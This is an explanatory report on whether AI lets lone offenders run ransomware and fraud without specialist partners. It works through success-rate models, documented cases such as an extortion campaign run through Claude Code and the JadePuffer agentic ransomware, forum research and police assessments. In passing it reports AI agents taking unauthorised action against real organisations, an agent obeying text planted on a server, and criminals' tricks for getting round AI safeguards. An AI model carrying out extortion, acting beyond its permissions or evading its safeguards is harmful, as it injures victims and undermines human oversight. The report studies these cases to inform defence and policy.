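| Get the victim to pay | 30% | 34% |

Multiplying the success rates of the nine steps before payment gives 6.4 percent without AI and about 10 percent with it. That is an increase of more than half, although no single step improved by more than 11 percentage points. The result is about 13 percent for an AI system that could solve every task in the two hacking benchmarks the researchers used.

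These figures are rough because multiplying the most likely value for each step ignores the uncertainty in the estimates. When the researchers simulated the full range of estimates, the chance of success with AI ran from 0.4 to 15 percent. The estimates in the last column came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers prompted to answer as five different security professionals. Nine human experts gave similar chances for each step but expected AI to cause a much larger rise in total harm, mainly because they foresaw more groups, more attempts or more damage. The figure for negotiation is the least reliable because no suitable test existed, so the researchers tied the estimate to a benchmark that includes cryptography puzzles.

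The model also assumes that the group still has ten people. It estimates how much AI helps them, but not how the group's size would change if AI took over some of their roles. Zero Energy suggests that this change could matter more than the gains at each step. If an agent can do in five hours what took a team several days, the number of staff no longer limits the number of attempts.

### Why a real target may be harder

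Zero Energy had no security team to notice the attack. AISI says its ranges lack defensive tools and active defenders, and don't penalize agents for setting off alerts. An agent that sets off dozens of alarms can still pass such a test, but at a well-defended company it might lose its access within minutes. Murray and colleagues also leave out improvements in defence, including defenders' own use of AI.

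A test range without defenders may be fairly realistic for a lone operator who is content with small victims, because many smaller firms have nobody watching for attacks either. Murray and colleagues cite a survey in which 34 percent of medium-sized companies used a second proof of identity at login, compared with 87 percent of large ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

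There is also some evidence that agents will act outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in July 2026 in which agents with internet access and some safety filters off took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, though nobody had told them to. This does not show how often such agents would succeed against a real company. Attacks by actual offenders are better evidence of that.

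The scam test differs from a real scam in that people were asked to install a free app, a much smaller step than sending their savings to a stranger. Gressel and colleagues warn against reading their 46 percent figure as a forecast of financial losses.

### The weakest step

When every step has to work, an attack is no more likely to succeed than the step most likely to fail. In the ransomware example, only about 30 percent of victims pay. Without AI, 1.9 percent of attempts end in a ransom. If AI did all the technical work perfectly, that would rise to about 30 percent but no higher, unless AI also made victims more willing to pay. Improving a weak step helps more than improving a strong one. Perfecting a step that works 50 percent of the time doubles the attacker's chances, while perfecting one that works 90 percent of the time raises them by only about a ninth.

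Offenders can get round a weak step by having an alternative or by trying more often. Two independent methods that each work 60 percent of the time give an 84 percent chance that at least one works. A group that makes 200 attempts a year, each with a 1.9 percent chance of success, can expect about four ransoms, and one that could afford 2,000 attempts would expect about 38 without getting better at anything. Cheap agents make the most difference by allowing more attempts, because a low success rate matters little when each attempt costs $50.

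Neither way helps when a step fails every time. Murray and colleagues' chain ends when the victim pays, so it omits the cash-out. An offender who cannot get money past an exchange's identity checks gains no more from 38 ransoms than from four.

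## What have lone operators done with AI so far?

Since August 2025, AI and security companies have published cases in which one person or a few people used AI to carry out attacks that would normally take a team. In the best-documented cases, AI broke into real networks, copied data and wrote the ransom notes. It is much less clear that the offenders made money. Only one case may have ended in a payment, and accounts of it conflict. Several offenders also had something that came, or may have come, from another criminal, such as a working password or a finished ransomware program.

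### The extortion of 17 organisations

The earliest case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models run commands on a computer, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic believes the operation may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

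Claude did work from most of the roles in a ransomware attack. It looked for vulnerable networks, collected passwords once inside, moved on to other machines and altered hacking tools so that antivirus software would not recognise them. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to suggest what each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that quoted those figures. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude's work on real victims' files is better evidence that AI can sort stolen data than earlier tests, which gave only indirect evidence.

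The operator set the goals and gave Claude a file of preferred methods, but Anthropic says Claude still made many decisions, including which data to copy. Each ransom note gave an email address for replies. Anthropic does not describe any negotiation, so the case does not show whether AI can do the negotiator's job. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that listed other ways to make money from each theft, such as selling the data to other criminals. Such a sale would require a handoff to those criminals, which the rest of the operation had avoided.

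There may have been another handoff at the start. Anthropic published reconstructions of the operator's instructions, not the originals, and one calls for breaking into companies "using supplied access details". The operator might have stolen those details earlier or bought them from an access broker.

Anthropic found the case through what it calls ad hoc threat hunting, which suggests that its staff went looking rather than responding to an automatic alarm. It banned the accounts, began building a detector for similar activity and passed technical details to partners. Anthropic mentions no arrest and does not say whether any victim paid.

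The operator was probably not a beginner. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that "a sophisticated actor" could now do alone what might once have required a team.

### A ransomware seller who relied on Claude

Anthropic described a very different offender in the same publication, a person based in the UK who had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025 for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package. The seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. AI made ransomware code somewhat cheaper, but criminals could already buy it cheaply.

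Claude replaced the developer here, but the seller was not a lone operator, because the business depended on customers to carry out the attacks. To find them, the seller posted advertisements, shared video demonstrations and dealt with buyers in private. In this case AI added a supplier to crime-as-a-service, and with it new handoffs.

Anthropic analysed the software and considered it capable, but reported no sales and no attacks that used it. It banned the seller's account.

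The same publication describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Copies of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, within two hours of Claude producing the code.

### Hundreds of firewalls

In November 2025, intruders used exposed login details to gain administrator control of a cloud account in under ten minutes, according to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*. Sysdig, a cloud security company, saw signs of AI in the attack, including attempts to connect to made-up account numbers. It is unclear how many people took part.

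AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking offender, or a very small group, got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, about 15 a day. A firewall controls the traffic entering and leaving a network, and its settings can reveal passwords and the layout of the network behind it. The offender did not need to discover new flaws, because the owners had left the firewalls' control pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second proof of identity. There were fewer than 600 victims, because some of the devices belonged to the same organisation or to one company that managed networks for others.

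The offender used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote most of the software and attack plans, and the other gave extra advice when the offender got stuck inside a network. The offender once uploaded the complete layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. Amazon's investigators wrote that so many custom tools would normally indicate a well-resourced development team.

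The plans included time estimates and expected success rates, but they often failed. According to the offender's notes, some targets had already installed the necessary updates or closed the way in, and one victim's main systems were "well-protected". When a plan did not fit, the offender could not adapt and moved on to easier targets. The offender still stole several organisations' complete databases of account passwords. They also targeted backup servers, as ransomware attackers do before encrypting data, but AWS reports no ransom demand.

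In the extortion of the 17 organisations, Claude carried out much of the attack itself. In the firewall campaign, AI mostly wrote plans and software for a person to use, and that person's limited skill held the attack back.

The firewall offender had access to hundreds of networks, which is what access brokers like Volkov sell. Amazon does not say what the offender planned to do with it, but selling it would have been an obvious way to make money without mastering the rest of a ransomware attack. AI could therefore produce more brokers as well as more lone operators.

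Amazon's staff discovered the campaign during routine work, when they found a server hosting the offender's tools. The offender had left attack plans, stolen data and source code on it, unencrypted and open to anyone.

### JadePuffer and the missing key

The AI Incident Database's *Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud infrastructure* includes a break-in on 10 May 2026 in which an AI agent reportedly reached an internal database and copied it. Sysdig concluded that the agent chose its commands during the attack rather than following a prepared script. The security company Sophos, alerted by an unusual machine on a customer's network, found tools that an offender had built with AI to test whether malware could get past security software. Sophos linked the activity to ransomware and data theft, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026).

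The best-known case came in late June. In *JADEPUFFER*, Michael Clark (2026), who directs threat research at Sysdig, called it the first documented case of agentic ransomware, meaning an AI agent ran the extortion operation from start to finish. Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer.

The agent got into a server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with entire databases, and left a ransom note. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code. After one failed login, it produced a working correction within 31 seconds.

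Clark gave several reasons for thinking that a language model was in control. The code contained plain-language comments explaining each step, including which databases were most valuable. The corrections fitted the specific errors and came faster than a person could have written them. The agent also acted on text that somebody had planted on the server, which a simple scanning program would have ignored.

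Clark told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026), that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. Some news coverage had wrongly described the attack as having no human involvement. The agent also used a working administrator password for the database, which it had not taken from the victim's systems. According to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, someone had obtained the password in an earlier break-in and given it to the operation. If the operator bought it, an access broker had a part in the attack.

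The agent displayed the encryption key once but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying the ransom. Comments in the code referred to a backup of the deleted databases on another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that one existed.

The Bitcoin address in the ransom note matches an example that appears throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation. It is also a real address that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and somebody moves every deposit out immediately. Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled it or the model had reproduced it from its training data. If the model had reproduced it, any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

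Clark told CyberScoop that the skill needed to run a full ransomware operation had fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent." Scholes (2026) reported in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought the operator looked like an amateur. Both can be right, because the AI may have taken an amateur through technical work that used to require a skilled attacker. But neither the AI nor the operator made sure that the victim had something to pay for.

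Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports, citing Sysdig, that the agent negotiated with the victim. Clark's own account includes a ransom note but no negotiation, so JadePuffer does not show that AI can negotiate with victims either.

The operator soon fixed the problem with the key. Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* on 20 July that the operator had returned to the same server with a purpose-built ransomware program that protected the key, so that the attacker could unlock the files after payment. The program was designed to encrypt about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, which Clark estimated would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. When the agent could not download the program onto the server directly, it wrote six scripts in less than five and a half minutes and found another way. The same contact email address appeared in both attacks.

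Clark saw no sign of stolen data in the second attack, so the operator could not threaten to publish anything. Meurs and colleagues found that victims pay much larger ransoms when attackers have copied their data as well as encrypting it. It is unclear whether the operator, the AI or another developer wrote the new ransomware.

ZeroFox, a security company, argues that the shortage of people who could link all the steps of an attack has very likely been the main limit on the supply of ransomware, and that JadePuffer shows an AI agent can make up for that shortage. The case supports this for the technical steps, but it is little evidence of whether a newcomer can persuade victims to pay and then spend the money.

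Sysdig could describe the attacks in detail because it had captured the agent's commands. The planted text, and Clark's mention of files captured inside a "jail", suggest that the server was a decoy for attackers, though he does not say so. If it was, the operator attacked the same decoy twice, the second time after Sysdig had published its findings.

### Three days in a company's cloud

Also in July 2026, the Israeli security company Sygnia reported that a lone attacker had used AI to take over much of an organisation's cloud systems in 72 hours. Sygnia thought the job would have taken weeks without AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*.

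The attacker got an access key through a weakness in an internet-facing application. AI then helped with four jobs at once: finding more passwords, creating ways to get back in, copying data and shutting down services to show the victim what the attacker could do. None of the techniques was new. Labour limited the number of attacks in the ten-person group that Murray and colleagues modelled, and running several jobs at once eases that limit for someone working alone.

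The victim's poor monitoring, loose account controls, and weak preparation for an incident made the attack easier. The published reports describe no serious mistake by the attacker.

The reports disagree about whether the extortion succeeded. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* says the attacker was able to "successfully extort the victim", but ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) calls it an extortion attempt. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1586* is cautious even about the use of AI, calling the attacker's methods "purportedly AI-assisted". This could be the only case in the series in which a lone operator collected a ransom, but the evidence is too thin to count it.

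Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a similar attack in which agents did the technical work and adjusted their plans as they went. The attacker also had an agent write the victim an 80-page audit of its security, listing dozens of weaknesses that the agents had exploited. Companies pay penetration testers to look for weaknesses and write reports like this.

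### A ransomware affiliate with an AI assistant

In the newest case, an affiliate of 3AM, an established ransomware group, attacked a network of schools in Britain between 10 and 19 September 2026. Coker (2026) reported in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* that the attacker copied 40 financial files, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them. Investigators could not work out how the attacker first got in.

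Bitdefender, the security company that investigated, concluded that a person and an AI model had shared the work. Its main evidence is the timing of the commands, which Baciu sets out in *3AM Hits European Schools*. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, regardless of how much of it had changed. One complete rewrite took 47 seconds. Moving on to a new task took minutes, and earlier, simpler commands had come two to sixteen minutes apart. Baciu infers that a person chose each task and the model kept trying until it worked. The clearest example was connecting the schools' separate networks, where one wrong setting makes the whole connection fail.

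An attacker with ready-made alternatives could also have made quick changes. But the commands contained a mistake typical of writing from memory without checking the manual, and the scripts had numbered versions and labelled their own output, as AI-written code often does. Baciu could not examine the attacker's computer, so Bitdefender does not know which model the attacker used or whether a person copied its suggestions over by hand.

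The attacker relied on the 3AM group, which rents its ransomware program to affiliates, so investigators could still follow the same links between the group and its customers. AI may have reduced the number of people the affiliate needed, but Bitdefender does not say how many took part. The company expects more attacks of this kind in 2027, because the AI does the repetitive work and attackers need no extra skill or money.

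### How alone were they?

| Case | People involved | Operator's skill | Roles AI took on | Help from other offenders | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 organisations, 2025 | Apparently one | Probably high | Broker, affiliate, developer, sorter of stolen data, writer of ransom notes | Possibly login details | None reported |
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | One seller, plus customers | Low | Developer | Customers would carry out the attacks | No sales reported |
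| Firewall campaign, 2026 | One or a very small group | Low to medium | Developer, planner, part of the broker's work | None known | None reported |
| JadePuffer, 2026 | Apparently one | Disputed | Affiliate, writer of the ransom note | Possibly a password and the later ransomware | None reported |
| 72-hour cloud attack, 2026 | One | Not stated | Much of the affiliate's work | None known | Accounts conflict |
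| 3AM attack on schools, 2026 | An affiliate of a ransomware group | Not stated | Part of the affiliate's work | The group's ransomware | None reported |

The 72-hour attacker comes closest to being a lone operator. JadePuffer's operator and the extortionist who targeted the 17 organisations may also qualify, depending on where their passwords came from. The firewall offender may have been alone but did not get as far as demanding a ransom, and the other two offenders had customers or a supplier.

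When a company describes an attacker as alone, it usually means that its investigators saw no sign of anyone else. Each company saw only part of what an offender did. Anthropic can see what a user asks Claude to do, but not what the user buys on a forum. Amazon saw the contents of a server, and Sysdig saw the commands that reached one. All three would have missed a broker who had sold the offender a password or a launderer who was waiting for the money.

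The operators varied widely in skill. The least skilled sold software to others, and the firewall offender gave up on well-defended targets. Someone who already had the skills apparently ran the most extensive extortion campaign. In these cases, AI seems to have helped weak operators complete the easy parts of an attack and let a strong one attack many more victims, though six cases are too few to establish a pattern.

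Nobody reported that AI had done the cash-out. The 17 organisations and JadePuffer's victim received demands for Bitcoin, which the operators would still have had to cash out. These accounts mention no launderer, but that doesn't mean the offenders could do without one, because most of the cases involved no known ransom.

The companies mention no arrests or convictions. Their investigators relied on traces left on victims' networks, on the offenders' own servers or in the offenders' use of an AI service. They did not discover any of the offenders through an informant or a partner's seized messages, which is how the FBI got some of its evidence against Volkov.

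### Who reports these cases?

Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that benefit from attention to AI-assisted crime. Sysdig, Sophos, Sygnia and Bitdefender sell protection against attacks, so alarming cases are good advertising for them. Anthropic sells the AI model Claude. Schneier (2025) called the attack on 17 organisations scary in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, but one of his readers suggested that Anthropic might be exaggerating Claude's part to make its product look powerful. The same reader pointed out that Anthropic had said little about how well the seller's ransomware worked.

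Anthropic also has a reason to play such cases down, since they show criminals using its product for months. Expel, which was sceptical about JadePuffer, sells security services too and may gain by correcting a competitor. Asking what each company could observe is more useful than weighing these motives.

Amazon's evidence is probably the strongest, because the offender wrote the notes for private use and had no reason to exaggerate the failures or the reliance on AI. Clark published much of the agent's code, so other experts could check his reasoning. Expel accepted that a model had carried out the attack but disputed what this showed about the operator. Anthropic had the users' conversations but published reconstructions, so outsiders have to trust its account. Bitdefender said it had inferred the use of AI from the attacker's behaviour.

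Reports of criminals using AI can also be mistaken. Tom's Hardware's *AI powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* explains that PromptLocker, which had been taken for criminal ransomware, was a prototype by researchers at New York University. The researchers estimated that a complete attack would use about $0.70 worth of commercial AI services. The prototype is evidence of what AI could do, but it doesn't show that criminals were using AI this way.

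The number of published cases is a poor guide to how common such attacks are. Sysdig alone reported the November 2025 break-in, the May 2026 one and both JadePuffer attacks, which may reflect where the company looks as much as what offenders do. An AI company can look for offenders only among its own users, and an attack in which AI leaves no obvious signs will be recorded as an ordinary one. Investigators may also overestimate how much of the work AI did in some attacks.

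The published failures are no more representative. Axios reports that many early AI-assisted attacks involved basic mistakes, such as exposed servers and AI prompts left in malware. Those mistakes also let investigators find an attack and recognise the use of AI. A careful operator would be harder to notice, and a victim who paid might keep quiet. The published cases therefore probably overstate how often lone operators fail, though nobody has the figures to say by how much.

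## Are criminals still buying from specialists?

Most criminals still seem to buy from specialists. Researchers who read underground forums up to July 2026 found that members still relied on ready-made tools and services, and European police describe ransomware groups adding AI features to win customers. But offenders who stop buying also stop leaving traces on forums and in suppliers' records, so it is easier to show that the trade has survived than to count how many buyers have left.

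### When does it pay to buy?

Besides paying a specialist, an offender has to find one, learn the going rate, agree terms and check that he got what he paid for. Ronald Coase called this extra burden "the cost of using the price system", according to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023). If that cost and the price together exceed the cost of doing the job himself, he has no reason to buy.

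Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, put this trade-off into a formula. If n people share a job, each person's net output is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

B is what each person produces before subtracting C, the cost of coordination. B rises with team size, n, because people who concentrate on fewer tasks get better at them. H is the general knowledge they can draw on. C also rises with n, because partners shirk, misunderstand one another or hold out for a bigger share. The best team size is where one more member would add as much to C as to B. The members need not belong to the same organisation, so a ransomware affiliate's access broker counts as part of his team.

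If B did not rise with n, the best team would be one person. AI favors smaller teams when it gives an offender a skill that he would otherwise need a partner, or years of practice, to get. But AI also lowers C, which makes it easier to work with more people. It can translate between a Russian developer and a Brazilian customer, turn a vague request into precise instructions, and search advertisements for a seller.

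Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of n people has gains from specialising of B = 4√n and a coordination cost of C = n. The best team, which maximises B − C, then has four members. If AI halves the cost of coordination, the best team grows to 16. If AI instead weakens the gains from specialising, so that B is 4 times the fourth root of n, the best team is one person. If both happen, it is two or three. Specialisation could therefore shrink or grow, depending on which effect is larger.

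Becker and Murphy expected specialisation to increase as knowledge grew. They note that probably no more than 15 percent of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent in the United States when they were writing. In their model, knowledge makes each specialist more productive. AI may work differently, because one system can write software, translate and sort documents for someone who has mastered none of these skills.

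They also point out that coordination costs depend on trust, enforceable contracts and stable laws. Criminals have little of these, so scam operators place a high value on the deposits that guarantee marketplaces hold. High coordination costs should make offenders quicker than legitimate firms to replace a partner with software.

These are the signs that would distinguish the two outcomes:

| What to measure | If offenders do more themselves | If offenders buy more |
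|---|---|---|
| Sales of code, access and labour | Fewer sales | More sales, and new kinds of service |
| Forum discussions | Advice on doing the work with AI | Advertisements for services built on AI |
| Ransom payments | More ransoms go whole to one person | More ransoms split between a group and its affiliates |
| People behind each attack | Fewer | More, from more countries |
| Number of ransomware names | Could rise | Could rise |

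Prices are not in the table because a falling price could mean that customers are leaving or that AI is helping sellers produce more for less. The number of ransomware names is nearly as ambiguous, since a new name could belong to a lone operator or to another customer of a service that rents out ransomware.

### Two futures for cybercrime

Hughes and colleagues compared what forum members were doing with two imagined futures, which they meant as extremes and not as predictions.

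In the "Stand-Alone Complex" scenario, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal gang, and developers sell the whole package on forums as a source of passive income. These gangs would still need people, partly because improvised tools break and police and technology companies keep changing their defences. They would also compete with each other for the same hijacked computers, servers and customers.

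The buyer in this future would work alone but would still depend on whoever sold him the AI that does a gang's work. A popular seller could become a chokepoint, and police who seized its records might find every customer.

In "Vibercrime", offenders adopt AI tools piecemeal while the business stays much the same. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI in ordinary language and paying little attention to the code it produces. Skilled developers become somewhat more productive, and one might maintain software for several gangs. Beginners flood the market with fragile products that they do not understand. Eventually, starting a criminal business might require far fewer staff.

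### What 97,895 forum threads contain

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept a whole thread if any post in it matched. This gave 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. They then removed threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895.

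The researchers used three methods to choose 3,203 threads to read. They took 300 at random, spread across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the 122 topics into which a computer program had grouped the threads. A language model picked the other 2,603 by looking for discussions of coding or hacking with AI. Two researchers read the chosen threads and sorted them by theme, and one of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

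About 80 percent of the threads the language model picked were relevant, but it almost always put them in the wrong category. Its choices alone would also have been misleading, because they came from the fairly small number of long discussions about coding, while the random samples showed that other uses of AI were much more common.

The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them to see what had changed. The language model had picked 548 of those, so the findings for 2026 depend heavily on the method that had skewed the earlier results towards coding.

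**Beginners got little help.** Forum members were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots advertised as free of safeguards and trained for crime. But most posts were requests for free access or speculation about the future, and few described anyone using these products successfully. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. People who could already program did find ordinary AI systems useful, mostly for routine tasks they used to solve by searching the web. Several warned that a user who cannot read code will not know which part has broken.

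Beginners also came to the forums to join a community and learn from other people, and many resented posts that a chatbot had written. An AI tutor does not replace that community, so new offenders may keep gathering in places that police can watch.

**Offenders kept buying ready-made tools.** They could already buy working scripts or get old ones free, so they had little reason to generate their own. The researchers found no serious malicious software for sale with a language model built into it. They also found no market for AI services to run servers, manage hijacked computers or handle the cash-out.

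**Most use was in low-profit, automated schemes.** Members used AI to fill websites with articles that earned advertising money, to write e-books, and to produce pictures and messages for romance fraud. Many schemes made at most a few hundred dollars a week. AI also damaged some of them. Website owners blamed Google's AI summaries for taking their visitors, and some romance fraudsters thought lonely people were turning to chatbots instead. A few responded by offering more personal attention from a real person at a higher price.

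**Safeguards made AI systems harder to misuse.** By late 2024, members were complaining that tricks for getting round an AI system's safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to downloadable models, which they found slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale use, though they do not stop a determined offender. They suggest tracking what criminals charge for getting round safeguards, much as Google tracked the black-market price of its accounts.

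### What changed in 2026

From January 2026, large numbers of forum members used Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. In a common type of thread, somebody announced a finished AI-built project and then could not make money from it.

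Many members reported that prices for software work were falling and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. This is the clearest sign in the study of specialists losing customers, although some of the work was legal. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that programmers who lose legitimate jobs might turn to crime. That would make human specialists more plentiful and cheaper, giving offenders a reason to keep hiring them.

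Other purchases grew. Members talked more about banks of mobile phones and rented home internet connections, which make automated accounts look like ordinary people. Demand also rose for ready-made instructions that teach an AI agent a particular task. Offenders who automate more apparently need more of what AI cannot produce, and some also buy AI expertise.

The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and large professional gangs. Some offenders may also have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube. Hughes and colleagues answer that a real transformation should still have produced a visible trade in AI tools, or at least shared guides. Looking for such evidence is a good test of the Stand-Alone Complex, in which somebody has a product to sell, but a weaker test of role absorption, because a person who uses Claude in place of a developer has nothing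 to advertise and good reason to keep quiet.

In their own data, discussion of using AI to mass-produce articles peaked early and then steadily declined, probably because, as they suggest, the methods had begun to work well.

### Signs of faster change

TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) scores the use of AI in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100 in 2026, up from 28 in 2024. TRM Labs rates AI use in scams as "mature", in hacking and ransomware as "emerging", and in the drug trade as the least advanced.

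Each score combines how much of the activity involves AI, how many stages of the crime show any use of it, and how advanced that use is. TRM Labs uses its own cryptocurrency data and published evidence, and relies on its experts' judgement where it cannot measure something. It scores each year separately, counting a capability only if a dated source shows that it existed by then.

The method can exaggerate change. One well-publicised case may be enough to show that AI has reached a new stage of ransomware, even if hardly anyone else uses it there. The score will also tend to rise as companies publish more about AI and crime. TRM Labs sells investigation software to governments and banks, so it benefits from concern about AI crime, though it does point out some weak figures, such as a 400-fold jump in reported losses to AI scams in a single quarter that came mostly from one report.

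The index's most useful figure is the share of scam reports in which AI played a part, which has grown about 13-fold since 2022. Even that share includes scams that only use AI as bait, such as fake "AI trading" programs. Among cryptocurrency scams with active websites, 17 percent claim to sell AI products. A fraudster can make that claim without using any AI, so the index is a poor measure of how many specialists AI has replaced.

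Police evidence suggests that criminals are trading more with each other as well as using more AI. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), which covers 2025, describes ransomware rental services that compete for affiliates by offering AI features and broader packages. Qilin, one of the largest, lets affiliates keep 80 to 85 percent of each ransom, one of the highest shares on offer. LockBit's latest version costs about $500 to join.

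DragonForce, another ransomware group, announced a service in August 2025 that analyses stolen data and prepares call scripts and letters to pressure victims. It can cost more than 20 percent of the ransom. AI can sort stolen data for a lone operator, yet DragonForce offers this to affiliates as a specialist service.

Criminals also still rent phone numbers from specialists on a large scale. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians whose network ran about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards and rented them to other criminals, who had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. Removing the network affected fraud, extortion and migrant smuggling. AI that can run thousands of conversations increases the need for such suppliers.

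Europol also expects AI agents to carry out entire crimes, and says offenders have begun to use them this way. In the same assessment, however, it describes agents in online fraud as still developing. The assessment relies mainly on qualitative information from investigations that Europol supported, and gives no count of such crimes.

### More ransomware names

Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. TRM Labs reports that the number of active groups rose 21 percent from 2024 to 2025, "potentially because of AI-enabled tools", while total payments were flat or falling.

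Police action is at least as good an explanation. *LLMs & Ransomware*, by the security company research team SentinelLABS, describes how arrests and sanctions broke up large groups such as LockBit and Conti, and small, short-lived crews took their place. Europol gives three causes: rivalry between criminals, police operations and new technology, which includes leaked ransomware code as well as AI.

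Europol found the same administrators and affiliates behind different brands, sharing servers and money-laundering arrangements. Many of the new brands may therefore belong to experienced offenders who still use the same suppliers.

Closed groups, an older type of offender, buy the least from specialists. Europol describes groups such as Cl0p and Play, whose members have probably worked together for years, write their own software and run many of their own servers. They are harder to identify because they seldom appear in the records that police seize from criminal services. An offender who used AI instead of buying those services would gain some of the same protection without needing trusted partners.

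### Why drug sellers are slow to use AI

AI has made the least progress in the drug trade. TRM Labs found that sellers use it mainly in marketing, for logos and product photographs. It found no evidence of AI use in drug manufacture, money laundering or cash-out, and has not observed anyone using AI to design new precursors.

Buyers are part of the reason. On the hidden websites where people buy drugs, they warn one another about markets that look AI-built, which they take as a sign of poor security. One seller posted AI-generated pictures that did not match the drugs he sent. Buyers warn that a photograph no longer proves a seller has the product.

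AI has raised what Becker and Murphy call coordination costs here. A stranger could once easily show that he was genuine with a photograph, but AI has made that proof useless. Similarly, on cybercrime forums, Hughes and colleagues found more fraudsters selling fake access to Claude and more members using chatbots to build a reputation. When good partners are harder to tell from bad ones, offenders may do more of the work themselves or deal only with people they already know. Drug sellers can do this only to a limited extent, because software cannot make or deliver drugs.

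The drug trade's online suppliers seem to be doing well without much AI. In June 2025, police closed Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users. A market called BlackOps opened the next month with about 42,000 items for sale, and had almost 64,000 by the end of November.

### Do criminals innovate only when they have to?

In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 RUSI commentary, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl give a reason why change might be slow. They argue that criminals copy whatever makes money and change their methods when a source of income closes, not when a new technology appears. Ransomware took off in the late 2010s using techniques that were nearly a decade old. The important changes were in the business: attacking organisations instead of individuals, dividing the work among specialists, collecting payment in cryptocurrency and building brands that victims would believe.

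Lyne and MacColl also doubt that easier break-ins would matter much, because gangs already have more victims than they can handle. When Cl0p stole data from over a thousand organisations through one piece of software, it apparently struggled to manage them all. Gangs lack the time and language skills to find valuable documents in the data they have stolen. Lyne and MacColl therefore expect AI to have its first real effect on this work, perhaps as a new specialist service. DragonForce's offer fits that prediction, as does Leak Bazaar, a market that opened in March 2026 to sell data stolen in ransomware attacks.

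This explains the behaviour of established gangs better than that of newcomers. Newcomers have no criminal income to protect, and they do not have more victims than they can handle. Experimenting has also become cheap, so offenders no longer need a crisis to make it worthwhile. Most of the lone operators in cases that companies have published do not seem to have been leaving a declining business.

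If Lyne and MacColl are right, successful police work could lead criminals to adopt AI faster. Ransom payments have been flat or falling while the number of gangs has grown, which may already be pushing many of them to try something new.

### How far does the evidence conflict?

The findings of Hughes and colleagues conflict less with those of TRM Labs than the headlines suggest. Hughes's team studied what ordinary forum members do and whether it works, while TRM Labs scored whether AI appears anywhere in a crime. A fraudster who translates his messages with a chatbot but still buys everything else would raise TRM Labs' index and leave the market for specialists intact. Both sources find AI most useful in fraud and similar schemes, less useful in hacking, and barely present in laundering.

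The sources disagree about beginners. TRM Labs writes that AI lets people with no technical skill run criminal schemes, and SentinelLABS also thinks that barriers to entry are falling. For ransomware, TRM Labs cites kits that a UK-based seller built with Claude, but Anthropic reported no sales of them. The forum study has better evidence about the typical beginner, who tried AI and got little from it. But it could easily miss the few who succeeded, and those few could still do a lot of harm.

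Nobody has figures that would settle whether criminals are still buying from specialists. In *AI crime*, an essay for the United Nations' crime research institute, Maras writes that "we don't really know" how common AI crime is, because countries have no shared definitions or system for collecting data. SentinelLABS calls outside knowledge of how criminals use AI "severely limited".

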